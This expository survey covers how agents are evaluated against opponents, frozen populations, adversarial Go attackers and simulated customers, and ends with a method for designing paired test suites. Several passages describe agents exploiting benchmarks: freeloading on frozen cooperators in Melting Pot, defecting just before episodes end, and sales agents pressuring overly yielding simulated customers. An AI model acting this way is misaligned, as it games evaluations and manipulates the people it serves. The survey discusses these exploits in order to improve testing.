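The trained opponents also give only a lower bound, because a better learning method might find more. In small games, researchers can avoid this by computing the best response exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does so for card-like games with hidden information, and measures how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. The average gain is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. The paper warns that tests against fixed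 opponents can reward "brittle agents" that profit from those opponents' quirks.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measures exploitability directly in current language models. The models played matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The prizes made some outcomes worth more than others. For each prompt, the researcher used half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best action, then scored that action against the other half. This keeps chance patterns in the replies from inflating the opponent's score.

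The opponent earned more than its equilibrium payoff, with gains ranging from 16% against Gemini 3.8 Flash to 56% against Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. When the models had access to a randomizer, the gains fell to between −1.5% and 14%. The models' choices were thus fairly predictable, and the randomizer removed most of that predictability.

A prompt can have a similar effect. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has a language model write down a random string and derive its choice from it. The model then scored about zero on average against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs, even though the programs could see the whole history of the match and the model could not. This is a good defence, but a player who cannot see the history also has no way to win points from a weak opponent.

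### How the choice of members changes the ranking

Lanctot and colleagues also tested language models as players. The model predicts the opponent's next throw from the history of the match, and the agent plays the throw that beats it. With the largest of four Chinchilla models (70 billion parameters), the agent reached a return of 201.0 and a combined score of 155.2, which would place it fourth among the programs.

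Two thirds of the model's points came from six opponents, including Rockbot and Freqbot2, each of which it beat by more than 800 points. Without those six, its return would have been about 79. The next table, calculated from the published match results, compares this model with a smaller one against different parts of the population.

| Opponents | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
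| All 43 programs | 198.6 | 201.0 |
| The ten highest-ranked | −50.4 | −8.1 |
| The other 33 | 274.0 | 264.4 |
| The other 33 without Inocencio | 257.8 | 260.7 |

Over the whole population, the models look equally good. The larger one does much better against strong opponents, and its within-population exploitability is correspondingly lower, at 45.8 compared with 165.4 for the smaller model. If only the 33 weaker programs had entered the contest, the smaller model would have ranked first. Its lead there comes entirely from its results against one program, Inocencio, which the smaller model beat by 793 points and the larger by 382. Adding or removing a single program can therefore reverse a ranking.

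These 43 programs are the ones that programmers happened to submit around 2000, along with the organiser's additions. Nobody chose them to represent the opponents that an agent will meet elsewhere. Several are very similar, such as Rockbot and Rotatebot, which plays the three throws in a fixed order. An agent that can beat one of these two will probably beat the other and score twice for the same skill.

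Training on the test population changes the result more than any reweighting. The learning program IMPALA reached a return of about 220 when it trained against all 43 programs, but 120 to 130 when it trained against 33 and played the remaining ten. The second figure is a better guide to how it would do against unfamiliar opponents. PopRL, the best learning agent in the benchmark, scored 247.0, just behind Iocainebot, but it had trained against every opponent in the test as well as a second copy of itself.

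Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, instead had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the playing programs, and used the 43 contest programs only for testing. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote a program to beat a mixture of its earlier programs. When the model had no information about the opponents it had to beat, the result still had a return of 135.3 but lost to one contest program by 614.2. When it could read its opponents' code and revise its own, the return was 159.8 and the largest loss was 37.7. The returns differ by about 25 points, so a developer who looked only at returns would have missed most of the improvement.

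A third version used AlphaEvolve, a more powerful search method that generates and selects many variants of a program. Its largest loss was 25.2, the smallest of the three, but its return was only 50.5. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs gradually dropped out of its training mixture, so it gained little from learning to beat them. The composition of a training population therefore also determines what an agent becomes good at.

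### Bargaining against the usual behaviour

Equilibrium play never loses on average in rock-paper-scissors, but it can do worse in bargaining. In the GLEE Competition, programs, language-model agents and people bargain and trade with one another. In one of its games, two players take turns proposing how to split a pot that loses value every round. An agent's score depends on its percentile among everyone who has played the same role under the same conditions.

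*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes a rule-based entrant that played 117,280 games. Equilibrium theory may assign most of the pot to the player with the stronger position, but most participants settle near an even split and may refuse a lopsided offer. The entrant therefore based its first demands on what the most successful tenth of earlier players had obtained, and asked for less in later rounds. In tests on recorded games, removing the rules that tied its play to the pool of participants lowered its rating by 274 to 330 points, or about 3 to 4 percentile points.

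A version that relied on equilibrium theory alone lost at least 418 points, even in games where the recordings determined all of the opponent's decisions. This result is consistent with the theory, because an equilibrium strategy is a best response to opponents who also play the equilibrium, and these didn't. A rating earned this way measures skill against a particular group of opponents. Srivastava and Aqlan note that the pool keeps changing, so fixed targets go out of date.

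The study also allows a rare comparison between live and replayed opponents. For 45 hours, one copy of the entrant always opened with an even split while two others played normally. That copy scored 188 fewer points per game than the others, give or take 60. In the replay test, where opponents repeated their recorded offers and accepted anything above a fixed threshold, the same change appeared to lower the score by 356 to 379 points. The replay test ranked the two policies correctly but showed roughly twice the difference, although the two tests also used somewhat different versions of the normal policy.

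### Frozen populations in mixed-motive games

Most encounters outside games mix competition and cooperation. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced about 85 test scenarios for such cases, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded them to more than 250. In Clean Up, for example, players earn points by harvesting berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Cleaning earns no points, so every player would rather leave it to others.

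Developers can train their agents in the game as much as they like, but never with the "background population" used in the test, a set of programs that the benchmark's designers trained beforehand and froze. In "visitor" scenarios, the agents under test are a minority and have to fit in with the background players' habits. In "resident" scenarios, they are the majority and have to cope with a few background players. In a third kind of scenario, copies of a single agent fill every place, to show what would happen if every player behaved like that agent.

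This design exposed weaknesses that training scores had hidden. Some agents had trained with shared rewards, so each was rewarded for the whole group's earnings. In Stag Hunt, where cooperating earns a lot if the others join in but little if they don't, two of these "prosocial" agents scored about as well among their own kind as their selfish versions did. Among unfamiliar players, their scores fell to near the level of random play. They had learned only to cooperate, another form of assumed deference, so defectors could take advantage of them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random, so neither kind of training was better in every game.

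In a chemistry game where players have to keep two reactions going, a learning program called OPRE did well in training and in other scenarios, but badly in those filled with copies of one agent. Some of OPRE's agents had apparently specialized in one job and relied on others to do the rest.

The main score counts only the earnings of the agents under test. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting the background players' earnings, which would reveal an agent that profits at their expense. They also note that any overall ranking of agents depends on the weight given to each scenario.

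To estimate the best possible score, they trained an "exploiter" on each test scenario, much as *ZSC-Eval* trains a best response to each partner in the kitchen game. The exploiters did not always get the highest score. In some competitive games, the background players were too strong for a beginner to learn from. In Clean Up, exploiters trained to maximize their own rewards failed because the game required cooperation. How well an exploiter's score estimates the best possible score therefore depends on how well its training went.

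Frozen players can still respond within an episode. Some are "grim reciprocators", which cooperate until another player defects and then retaliate. But they follow the same rule in the next episode, whatever happened in the last one. In one Clean Up scenario in *Melting Pot 2.0*, an agent can clean once to get the others to cooperate, then safely stop and benefit from their cleaning, because they never revise their rule. People who met this agent every day would presumably stop cleaning for it or exclude it. An agent can also defect just before an episode ends, since the players in the next episode won't remember it. Melting Pot therefore measures how an agent behaves among strangers, but not how its reputation would affect it later.

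Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied the design to language-model agents in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Their 2024 contest had five settings, including haggling over prices and organizing workers for collective action. All contestants used the same language models and submitted only the code around them, such as a memory or a method for making decisions. The background players' behaviors included being stubborn, being naively altruistic and cooperating only if others did.

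The organisers first ranked the agents in scenarios that contestants had not seen, and the top five then played one another to decide the winner. In the ranking, agents faced players that the organisers had designed, while the finalists faced other successful entrants, who may be harder to take advantage of. An agent that does well among finalists may not do well among stubborn or naive players, so the final and the ranking measure different things. The agents did moderately well at negotiation but had trouble persuading others or enforcing a norm. These results are from 2024, and current models may do better.

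### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like many game programs, KataGo had learned by self-play. It chooses each move using a neural network and a search through possible continuations, with the amount of search measured in "visits". With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

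An attacker was trained in games against a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves and could query KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this trick, a second attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength and still won 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

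The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, but amateurs can beat the attacker. No single scale of playing strength can represent these results. A developer who tested KataGo against a pool of the world's best players would have left the attacker out, and KataGo would have looked nearly unbeatable. Human experts have since learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help.

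Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its self-play training. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which a new attacker and an improved defender trained in turn. For the third, they built a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness. The table shows how often attackers won. The figure for the first defence at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

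| Defence | Earlier attackers | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from the attack | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few per cent | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Different network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All three defences would have passed a test against the earlier attackers. But newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring that a human would find no harder to deal with than the original. One attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with a new tactic, getting KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. After KataGo's developers also added positions from the new attacks to its training, another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

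The defences still helped, because attackers needed more training or won less often, especially when the defender searched more. One newly trained attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. The strongest attacker against that defender needed 26% as much computation to train as the defender did. An attacker with less computation might fail, so a test with trained opponents should report how much computation they used, since opponents that find no weakness may have stopped training too soon.

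Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one attacker that stayed the same took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. The defence was limited by how quickly the researchers could produce new attackers.

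## Simulated customers for language-model agents

A customer usually wants a customer-service agent to succeed, unlike an opponent in a game. But customers forget order numbers, misread questions and lose patience, and the agent has to cope with this. Researchers mostly test these agents, which are language models, by having a second language model play the customer.

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline. The agent receives the company's policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database. The simulated customer receives written instructions that the agent cannot see. It can read the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and it ends the conversation when it is done.

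One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The policy allows only one. However the conversation goes, the agent succeeds if the return of the bottle is its only change to the database and its messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

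This score is fast and objective, but it can miss a breach of policy. The policy requires the agent to ask Mei to confirm the return before issuing it, but an agent that skips this step still passes.

The customer's wording varies between runs, so an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore also report pass^k, the chance that *k* independent runs of a task all succeed. If *c* out of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs scores 75% for *k* = 1 but 15/70, or 21%, for *k* = 4.

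In *τ-bench*, the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers also have a simulated phone, so the agent may have to talk them through turning off airplane mode. When the customer rather than the agent operated the phone, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points for one model and 25 for another. Both models are now old, but the comparison is still a good way to separate an agent's technical knowledge from its ability to guide someone.

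The phone also made the simulated customer more reliable, because the software determines what the customer sees and can do. Reviewers found customer errors in 16% of the telephone conversations, 40% of the shop conversations and 47% of the airline conversations. In 13% of the airline conversations, an error made the task impossible to complete, so even a perfect agent would have been wrongly blamed for failing.

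### Recorded, simulated and real customers

The customer in these tests reacts to the agent but does not adapt to it, because its instructions stay fixed and it keeps no record of earlier conversations. A simpler design gives every agent the same recorded customer messages, and a more expensive one uses real people.

Suppose an agent in a recording asks for an order number and the customer replies, "It's 1042." The agent then asks whether to refund the customer's card, and the customer replies, "Yes, please." A new agent tested against this recording asks for the customer's name first and gets the reply, "It's 1042." It then asks whether the customer would prefer a refund or a replacement and gets the reply, "Yes, please." If it guesses wrong, the mistake counts against it, though a real customer would have cleared up the misunderstanding. But another agent could announce a refund without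 asking anything and still receive the order number and the customer's apparent consent.

Users' corrections are especially hard to replay because they make sense only if the new agent repeats the old one's mistake. *PersonaForge* (2026) reports that users pointed out errors in 38.7% of longer sessions with AI agents, and that 36% of these corrections came after the agent had used a tool.

Fixed messages can still work when the conversation doesn't depend much on the agent's answers. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) used scripted users to test how assistants respond to signs of risk. A language model flagged 55 of 750 user messages as not quite following from the assistant's reply, but the researcher who reviewed them thought none was jarring enough to affect the conversation. In one case, the assistant refused to help plan a trip, and the user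 later asked for help with the trip as if nothing had happened. A real user might plausibly do that, but another might have argued or left, and the script didn't allow for either.

Replay is also useful for isolating a cause. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes an assistant's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages the same, to find out whether the assistant's own words cause it to make mistakes later. The researchers state that this leaves out any effect the changed replies would have had on what the user wrote next. In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead keep the assistant close to a recorded dialogue to compare simulated users with the real one. This is reasonable because they are testing the simulated user.

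A simulated customer can also combine fixed rules with language models. In *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), one model assesses what the agent's reply has achieved, fixed rules determine whether the customer should supply information, object or move on, and another model writes the message. The researchers chose this design because a free-form simulator could drift from its instructions or reveal facts too early.

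### People in place of the simulator

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

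These models were more polite and more forthcoming than people. GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29%. In one task, a person returning an air purifier answered in fragments and took eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and took three. In another, the agent had found the wrong flight booking. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologized and told the agent to add three bags to a booking the agent had just questioned.

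If anything, the human success rate may be too high. The researchers screened the conversations with a language model and kept only those in which it rated the participant's role-playing as good. This may have removed some of the most awkward customers.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulator less cooperative by telling GPT-5 mini, on 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. Overall, the simulator became less like the human participants, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from its success rates with people.

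When four models trained specifically to imitate users or behave like humans played the customer, success rates were lower than with human customers. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites similar drops as a sign that such models expose weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. Zhou and colleagues instead blame the models' poor ability to follow complex instructions, and note that one sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A lower success rate therefore does not show that a simulated customer is more realistic.

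The participants also disagreed with the database score, judging the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench counted as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it counted as successes. Customers cannot see the database and may not know the policy, so they may be happy with an agent that gave them a refund that the policy forbids. The comparison of 63.6% with 77.8% uses only the database score, so it does not show how much simulators distort customer satisfaction.

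### Errors that depend on the task and the speaker

Two months earlier, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar comparison with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which of four models played the customer. A developer who changed the customer model between tests of two versions of an agent could mistake a difference of nearly nine percentage points for an improvement in the agent.

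The comparison with people used tasks that the agent had already attempted five times with a simulated customer, with three tasks chosen for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. With US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations on the tasks it had always failed in simulation. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded in only 39.0% of conversations.

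Part of the first difference comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that solves a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so it could probably sometimes solve some of the "0%" tasks even with the simulator. When the researchers later told the simulator to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. This selection effect explains the drop from 60% to 39% less convincingly, but that figure is based on only three tasks.

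The simulator also matched some groups of people better than others. Averaged over the six difficulty levels, the absolute gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants under 35, the gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for both speakers of African American Vernacular English and people in India. The agent itself succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

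The less polite simulator improved the match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian and Kenyan participants, but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerian participants. There may be no single level of politeness that suits everyone.

Simulators can inflate an agent's average success, as one study finds, and still underestimate its success on the hardest tasks, as the other finds. Seshadri and colleagues gave every difficulty level equal weight, and their agent averaged 50.0% with the simulator and 45.2% with US participants. Zhou and colleagues used all the tasks and a stronger agent, so tasks the agent had almost no chance of completing probably counted for less and the inflation for more. People vary more than simulators do, so on a hard task some may happen to phrase a request in a way that works. Because the direction of the error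 varies between tasks, no fixed correction would work, as with crashes in replayed traffic.

A developer may also misjudge what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24% of those with people. People caused most of the other failures with people, for instance by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. A good agent could perhaps have prevented some of these by checking what the customer meant.

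Neither study had people talk to more than one agent, so neither shows whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) reports that making a simulated user give more favourable feedback to one chosen agent changed the agents' scores and ranks. Four existing methods for checking simulators failed to detect this.

### Customers who say too much

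An over-cooperative simulated customer can hide an agent's assumption that customers will accommodate it. For example, an agent that never asks for an order number relies on the customer to offer it, but testers won't notice this if every simulated customer volunteers the number.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its simulated customers are explicitly instructed to wait until the agent asks for information. Seven models played the customers in 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent, and another language model checked each conversation against criteria based on the customer's instructions. In one telephone task, the customer opened by giving a name and phone number before the agent had asked for either.

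The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on who played the customer. On the shop tasks alone, it ranged from 58.8% to 88.6%. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer had broken at least one of its instructions.

The simulated customers' most common fault was revealing information too early, with 480 cases. When this happened, the agent's success rate was only 4.3 points lower on average, and slightly higher in the typical comparison. Straying from the goal, for example by stopping early, was less common, with 134 cases, but it lowered the success rate by 51.5 points. Someone who looks only at success rates will therefore miss the most common fault.

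The fault changed what the test measured. In successful conversations with talkative customers, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions. The early disclosure barely affected GPT-5.5's score, probably because it would have asked for the missing details anyway. A weaker agent might not have asked, but Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent, so they could not observe how much the disclosure would inflate a weaker agent's score.

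Their measure is also one of instruction-following, not realism. Real customers sometimes give their name and number unprompted, so a simulator that never does is unrealistic in that respect. But if a task is meant to test whether the agent asks for these details, the simulated customer has to withhold them until asked.

Simulated customers who cooperate too readily are not fully comparable to simulated drivers who yield too easily. A driver who yields loses time that the agent gains, but a customer who volunteers an order number loses nothing and gets help sooner, so an agent that benefits is not exploiting anyone. Yielding also leaves the agent's destination unchanged, whereas an agreeable customer may accept the wrong product. In one τ-bench task, the simulated customer approved a lamp without checking its features, and the agent failed because it was the wrong lamp. Over-cooperation can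 therefore lower a score as well as raise it, which may be another reason simulators underestimate success on some tasks.

Testing with people who don't respond worked for robots in crowds, but it does not work for language-model agents that serve customers, because an agent cannot find out what a silent customer wants.

### Customers who argue or leave

The people in both τ-bench studies were playing assigned roles. Someone told to book a flight may get annoyed, but will not decide against the trip. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, therefore used 2,790 real conversations between a language-model sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. He gave a simulator the beginning of each conversation and compared its next message with the customer's actual reply.

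Customers who did not buy expressed resistance in 25.1% of real messages, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. They weighed up the purchase in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. On a five-step scale from resisting to deciding, the simulated messages were 0.40 steps too close to deciding for these customers, but only 0.09 steps for those who eventually paid. Chen concludes that simulators fail to reproduce customers who are about to leave.

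However, even a perfect simulator would show part of this contrast, because it has no information about how the conversation will end. If half of all customers refuse at a certain point, a perfect simulator will also refuse half the time, whichever customer it is playing. Real customers who refuse are less likely to buy later, so the simulator will look too keen compared with non-buyers and too reluctant compared with buyers.

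The simulator in this study had a real bias, since it was too keen for both groups. When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, the overall bias shrank to a fifth of its original size, but the difference between the groups hardly changed. He takes this as evidence that better instructions cannot solve the problem. One would also expect this result if much of the remaining difference came from the simulator's lack of information about the outcome.

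Simulated users may also fail to argue when a person would. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) looked at conversations in which the assistant challenged or endorsed something the user had said. The main simulator, a GPT model, changed its resistance in response far less than real users did, and tended to repeat its request instead. Whether it objected depended mostly on whether the assistant was wrong, and it sometimes corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold. Telling it to limit its knowledge helped, and two Claude models and another GPT model behaved more like real users even without that instruction.

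In sales, an agent can do something like exploit a simulated customer's readiness to yield. After a sales pitch, Chen's simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time and real ones 45%. A developer who used such simulated customers to choose or train a sales agent would favour one that applies too much pressure.

### Training with simulated users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the simulator used to train an assistant affects how well it helps real people. They trained several copies of a small language model by trial and error, each with a different simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model after further training on messages real people had written to chatbots.

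The next table shows the scores out of 100 that language-model judges gave the assistants in conversations with three simulated users. The researchers made the last simulated user from later conversations and did not use it to train any assistant.

| Assistant's training partner | Tested with role-playing model | Tested with model of real users | Tested with second model of real users |
|---|---|---|---|
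| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Role-playing model | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Model of real users | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants score about the same in the first column but almost ten points apart in the other two. Robots trained in responsive crowds showed the same pattern, doing well until the pedestrians stopped making room for them.

The results of the trial with people agreed with the last two columns. The 283 participants worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns, choosing between two assistants' replies at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the model of real users to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing model 57.3% of the time.

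Training with a role-playing model improved the assistant more when that model was given a real person's opening message and a trait such as impatience. On a benchmark of real requests, the resulting assistant beat the untrained one in 61.3% of comparisons, up from 55.4% with plain role-play. The assistant trained with the model of real users won 68.4%. Enlarging the model of real users brought a significant further gain, but using a larger language model for the role-play did not.

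These were small writing assistants with no company policy to follow and no database to change. Suh and colleagues leave tests like τ-bench to future work, and it is uncertain whether the result would carry over. UserLM-8B, one of the specialised models that did poorly as τ-bench customers, was trained in much the same way as their best training partner. In an open conversation about a blog post, a simulated user can wander off topic without doing much harm. But if a simulated customer loses track of which item it is supposed to return, the agent may be trained on a failure it could not have prevented.

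## How to build a test suite in which responses count

A tester can find out how much an agent depends on its counterparts by changing how they respond and keeping everything else the same. The procedure below uses the example of an automated car merging from a slip road into a lane where another car is approaching. With small changes, the procedure also works for robots, games and customer service.

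### Listing the responses

The tester begins by writing down what the other party might do and what the agent should do in each case. At the merge, the approaching driver may make room, hold his speed, speed up to close the gap, fail to notice the agent, or start to make room and then change his mind. If he makes room, the agent should take the gap. Otherwise it should be ready to slow down and merge behind him. In customer service, a customer may volunteer an order number, wait until the agent asks for it, or give the wrong one.

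Each entry needs at least one scenario, or the suite cannot detect an agent that handles it badly. A scripted counterpart is enough where the right action is obvious, as in the unit tests for the kitchen game. A scenario doesn't need a responsive counterpart if nothing the other party does could change the outcome.

### Same start, different drivers

The tester then runs each scenario from the same starting position with at least four kinds of counterpart.

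| Counterpart | What the approaching driver does | What the run can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Repeats the recorded speeds | How the agent drives while it stays close to the recording |
| Firm | Holds his speed, and brakes only to prevent an imminent crash | Whether the agent relies on others giving way |
| Yielding | Makes room once the agent signals | Whether the agent uses a gap that someone offers |
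| Reactive | Decides from the agent's position, speed and signal | Whether the agent can settle who goes first |

The firm driver needs an emergency brake. Without one, he would act like a replayed driver, and the test would carry the same risk of falsely blaming the agent. If a bad merge forces him to brake hard, the tester can count that against the agent. Firm and yielding drivers should also travel at the same normal speed, so that any difference in results comes from yielding and not from slow traffic.

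Some simulators already support such comparisons. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) offers both ordinary IDM cars and cars that deliberately get in the agent's way. *Apollo World* can rerun a scene with the same road users and destinations while varying how assertively those road users drive. Each destination includes a position and heading but no arrival time, so a car can still wait. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) changes only the software that moves the other vehicles, and gives a planner zero for any scenario it fails to complete. If the test dropped those scenarios instead, a planner could raise its average by failing to complete the hardest ones.

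For camera-based agents, the counterparts also have to look the same. *RECAST* (2026) tested one driving program twice with the same rebuilt backgrounds, changing only the method that drew the other car. The program avoided a collision in 22.2% of runs with one method and 63.0% with the other. When a tester replaces a replayed car with a reactive one, the new car may be seen from angles the recording cameras never captured, and the tester may then blame its behavior for failures caused by how badly it was drawn.

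### Counterparts the agent has not met

An agent may do well in all four conditions because it trained in them. Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023) used the driving simulator *Waymax* to train one program among replayed cars and another among IDM cars, then tested each in both kinds of traffic. The program trained with IDM cars collided in 6.5% of runs among IDM cars and 25.2% among replayed ones. The program trained with replayed cars collided in 4.9% of runs among IDM cars and 8.7% among replayed ones.

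Some of the collisions in the 25.2% must have been wrongly blamed on the IDM-trained program, since the replayed cars could not brake. But the other program met the same replayed cars and collided about a third as often, so most of those collisions were avoidable. The researchers think the IDM-trained program had little reason to learn to avoid collisions because IDM cars stopped for it.

At least one whole family of counterparts should therefore stay out of training. New settings of a familiar model are a weaker test. For example, BehaviorBench's three driving styles share one network, so an agent that trained with two of them has already encountered much of the third's behavior.

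The suite also needs counterparts that adapt. One kind learns about the agent over many encounters, like a commuter who meets the same robotaxi every morning. The test has to last longer than this counterpart's memory. Testers find another kind by searching for behaviour that makes this particular agent fail. As with exploitability in games, such a search gives only a lower bound on the agent's weakness. The report should therefore state how many encounters the search used, how much computation it took, and whether it had access to the agent's internal workings. For example, "no failures in 100,000 simulated merges" is more informative than "no failures found".

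### Two hundred merges

Suppose a tester runs agent A through 200 merges, once with a yielding driver and once with a firm one. The agent passes a run if it enters the lane before the slip road ends, without colliding or forcing the other driver to brake in an emergency. The figures here are invented.

| Agent A | Passes with firm driver | Fails with firm driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes with yielding driver | 146 | 44 | 190 |
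| Fails with yielding driver | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

A passes 95% of merges with yielding traffic and 75% with firm traffic, a response gap of 20 points. Only the 48 merges with different outcomes contribute to the gap. If *b* merges fail only with the firm driver, *c* fail only with the yielding one, and *n* is the total, then

gap = (b − c) / n = (44 − 4) / 200 = 0.20

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(48 − 8) / 200 ≈ 0.032

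The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from about 14 to 26 points. Treating the two sets of runs as unrelated would give 13 to 27, which is hardly wider, because A's results with the two drivers are only weakly correlated. In this example, the main benefit of pairing is a list of 44 merges that the developer can watch to see what went wrong.

The formula assumes that the 200 merges are independent. If they are ten variations on each of 20 slip roads, the true interval is probably wider. *RECAST* handles this kind of problem by resampling whole scenes. It draws scenes at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference, 200,000 times in all. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For the two ways of drawing a car, the difference was 40.7 points, with an interval from 25.9 to 55.6. The tester with 20 slip roads would resample the roads in the same way.

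Agent B passes 184 merges with yielding traffic and 178 with firm traffic, a gap of 3 points. If ten of its merges fail only with the firm driver and four fail only with the yielding one, the interval for that gap runs from about −1 to 7 points, so B may not depend on yielding. Agent A ranks first by 3 points with yielding traffic, but B ranks first by 14 with firm traffic.

The evidence is stronger for B's lead with firm traffic than for A's lead with yielding traffic. We don't know which merges both agents passed, but if we treat their runs as independent, the interval for B's lead is about 7 to 21 points and the interval for A's is about −2 to 8. A developer who tested only with yielding drivers would have chosen A for an advantage that may be due to chance.

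Such reversals occur on BehaviorBench's 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, which *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* reports alongside its interactive ones. PDM-Closed beats the self-play planner among IDM cars, 63.9 to 58.1, but loses among cautious cars, 47.7 to 52.3. PDM-Closed also leads in replayed, SMART and self-play traffic, while the self-play planner leads with all three driving styles and their mixture.

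### Choosing the weights

To choose between A and B, the developer needs to know the share of drivers who are firm, *w*. A passes 95 − 20*w* per cent of merges and B passes 92 − 3*w* per cent. The two are equal when *w* is 3/17, or about 18%. In the earlier crossing example, 15% of drivers did not yield. With that share, A would pass 92.0% of merges and B 91.6%, a difference too small to matter.

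Published benchmarks often average over the kinds of traffic they include, which amounts to guessing the share *w*. Reporting the results for each counterpart, and the value of *w* at which the ranking changes, is better because a reader with traffic data from one city can then work out which agent does better there. A developer who needs a single number should fix the weights before seeing the results, since in this example she could otherwise choose weights that make either agent win.

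Ranking agents by their lowest score against any counterpart avoids estimating *w*, and favours B by 89 to 75. But it gives all the weight to one kind of driver, however rare, and adding a more hostile counterpart can change the whole ranking. The shares of each kind of driver may also change as drivers learn how the agent behaves.

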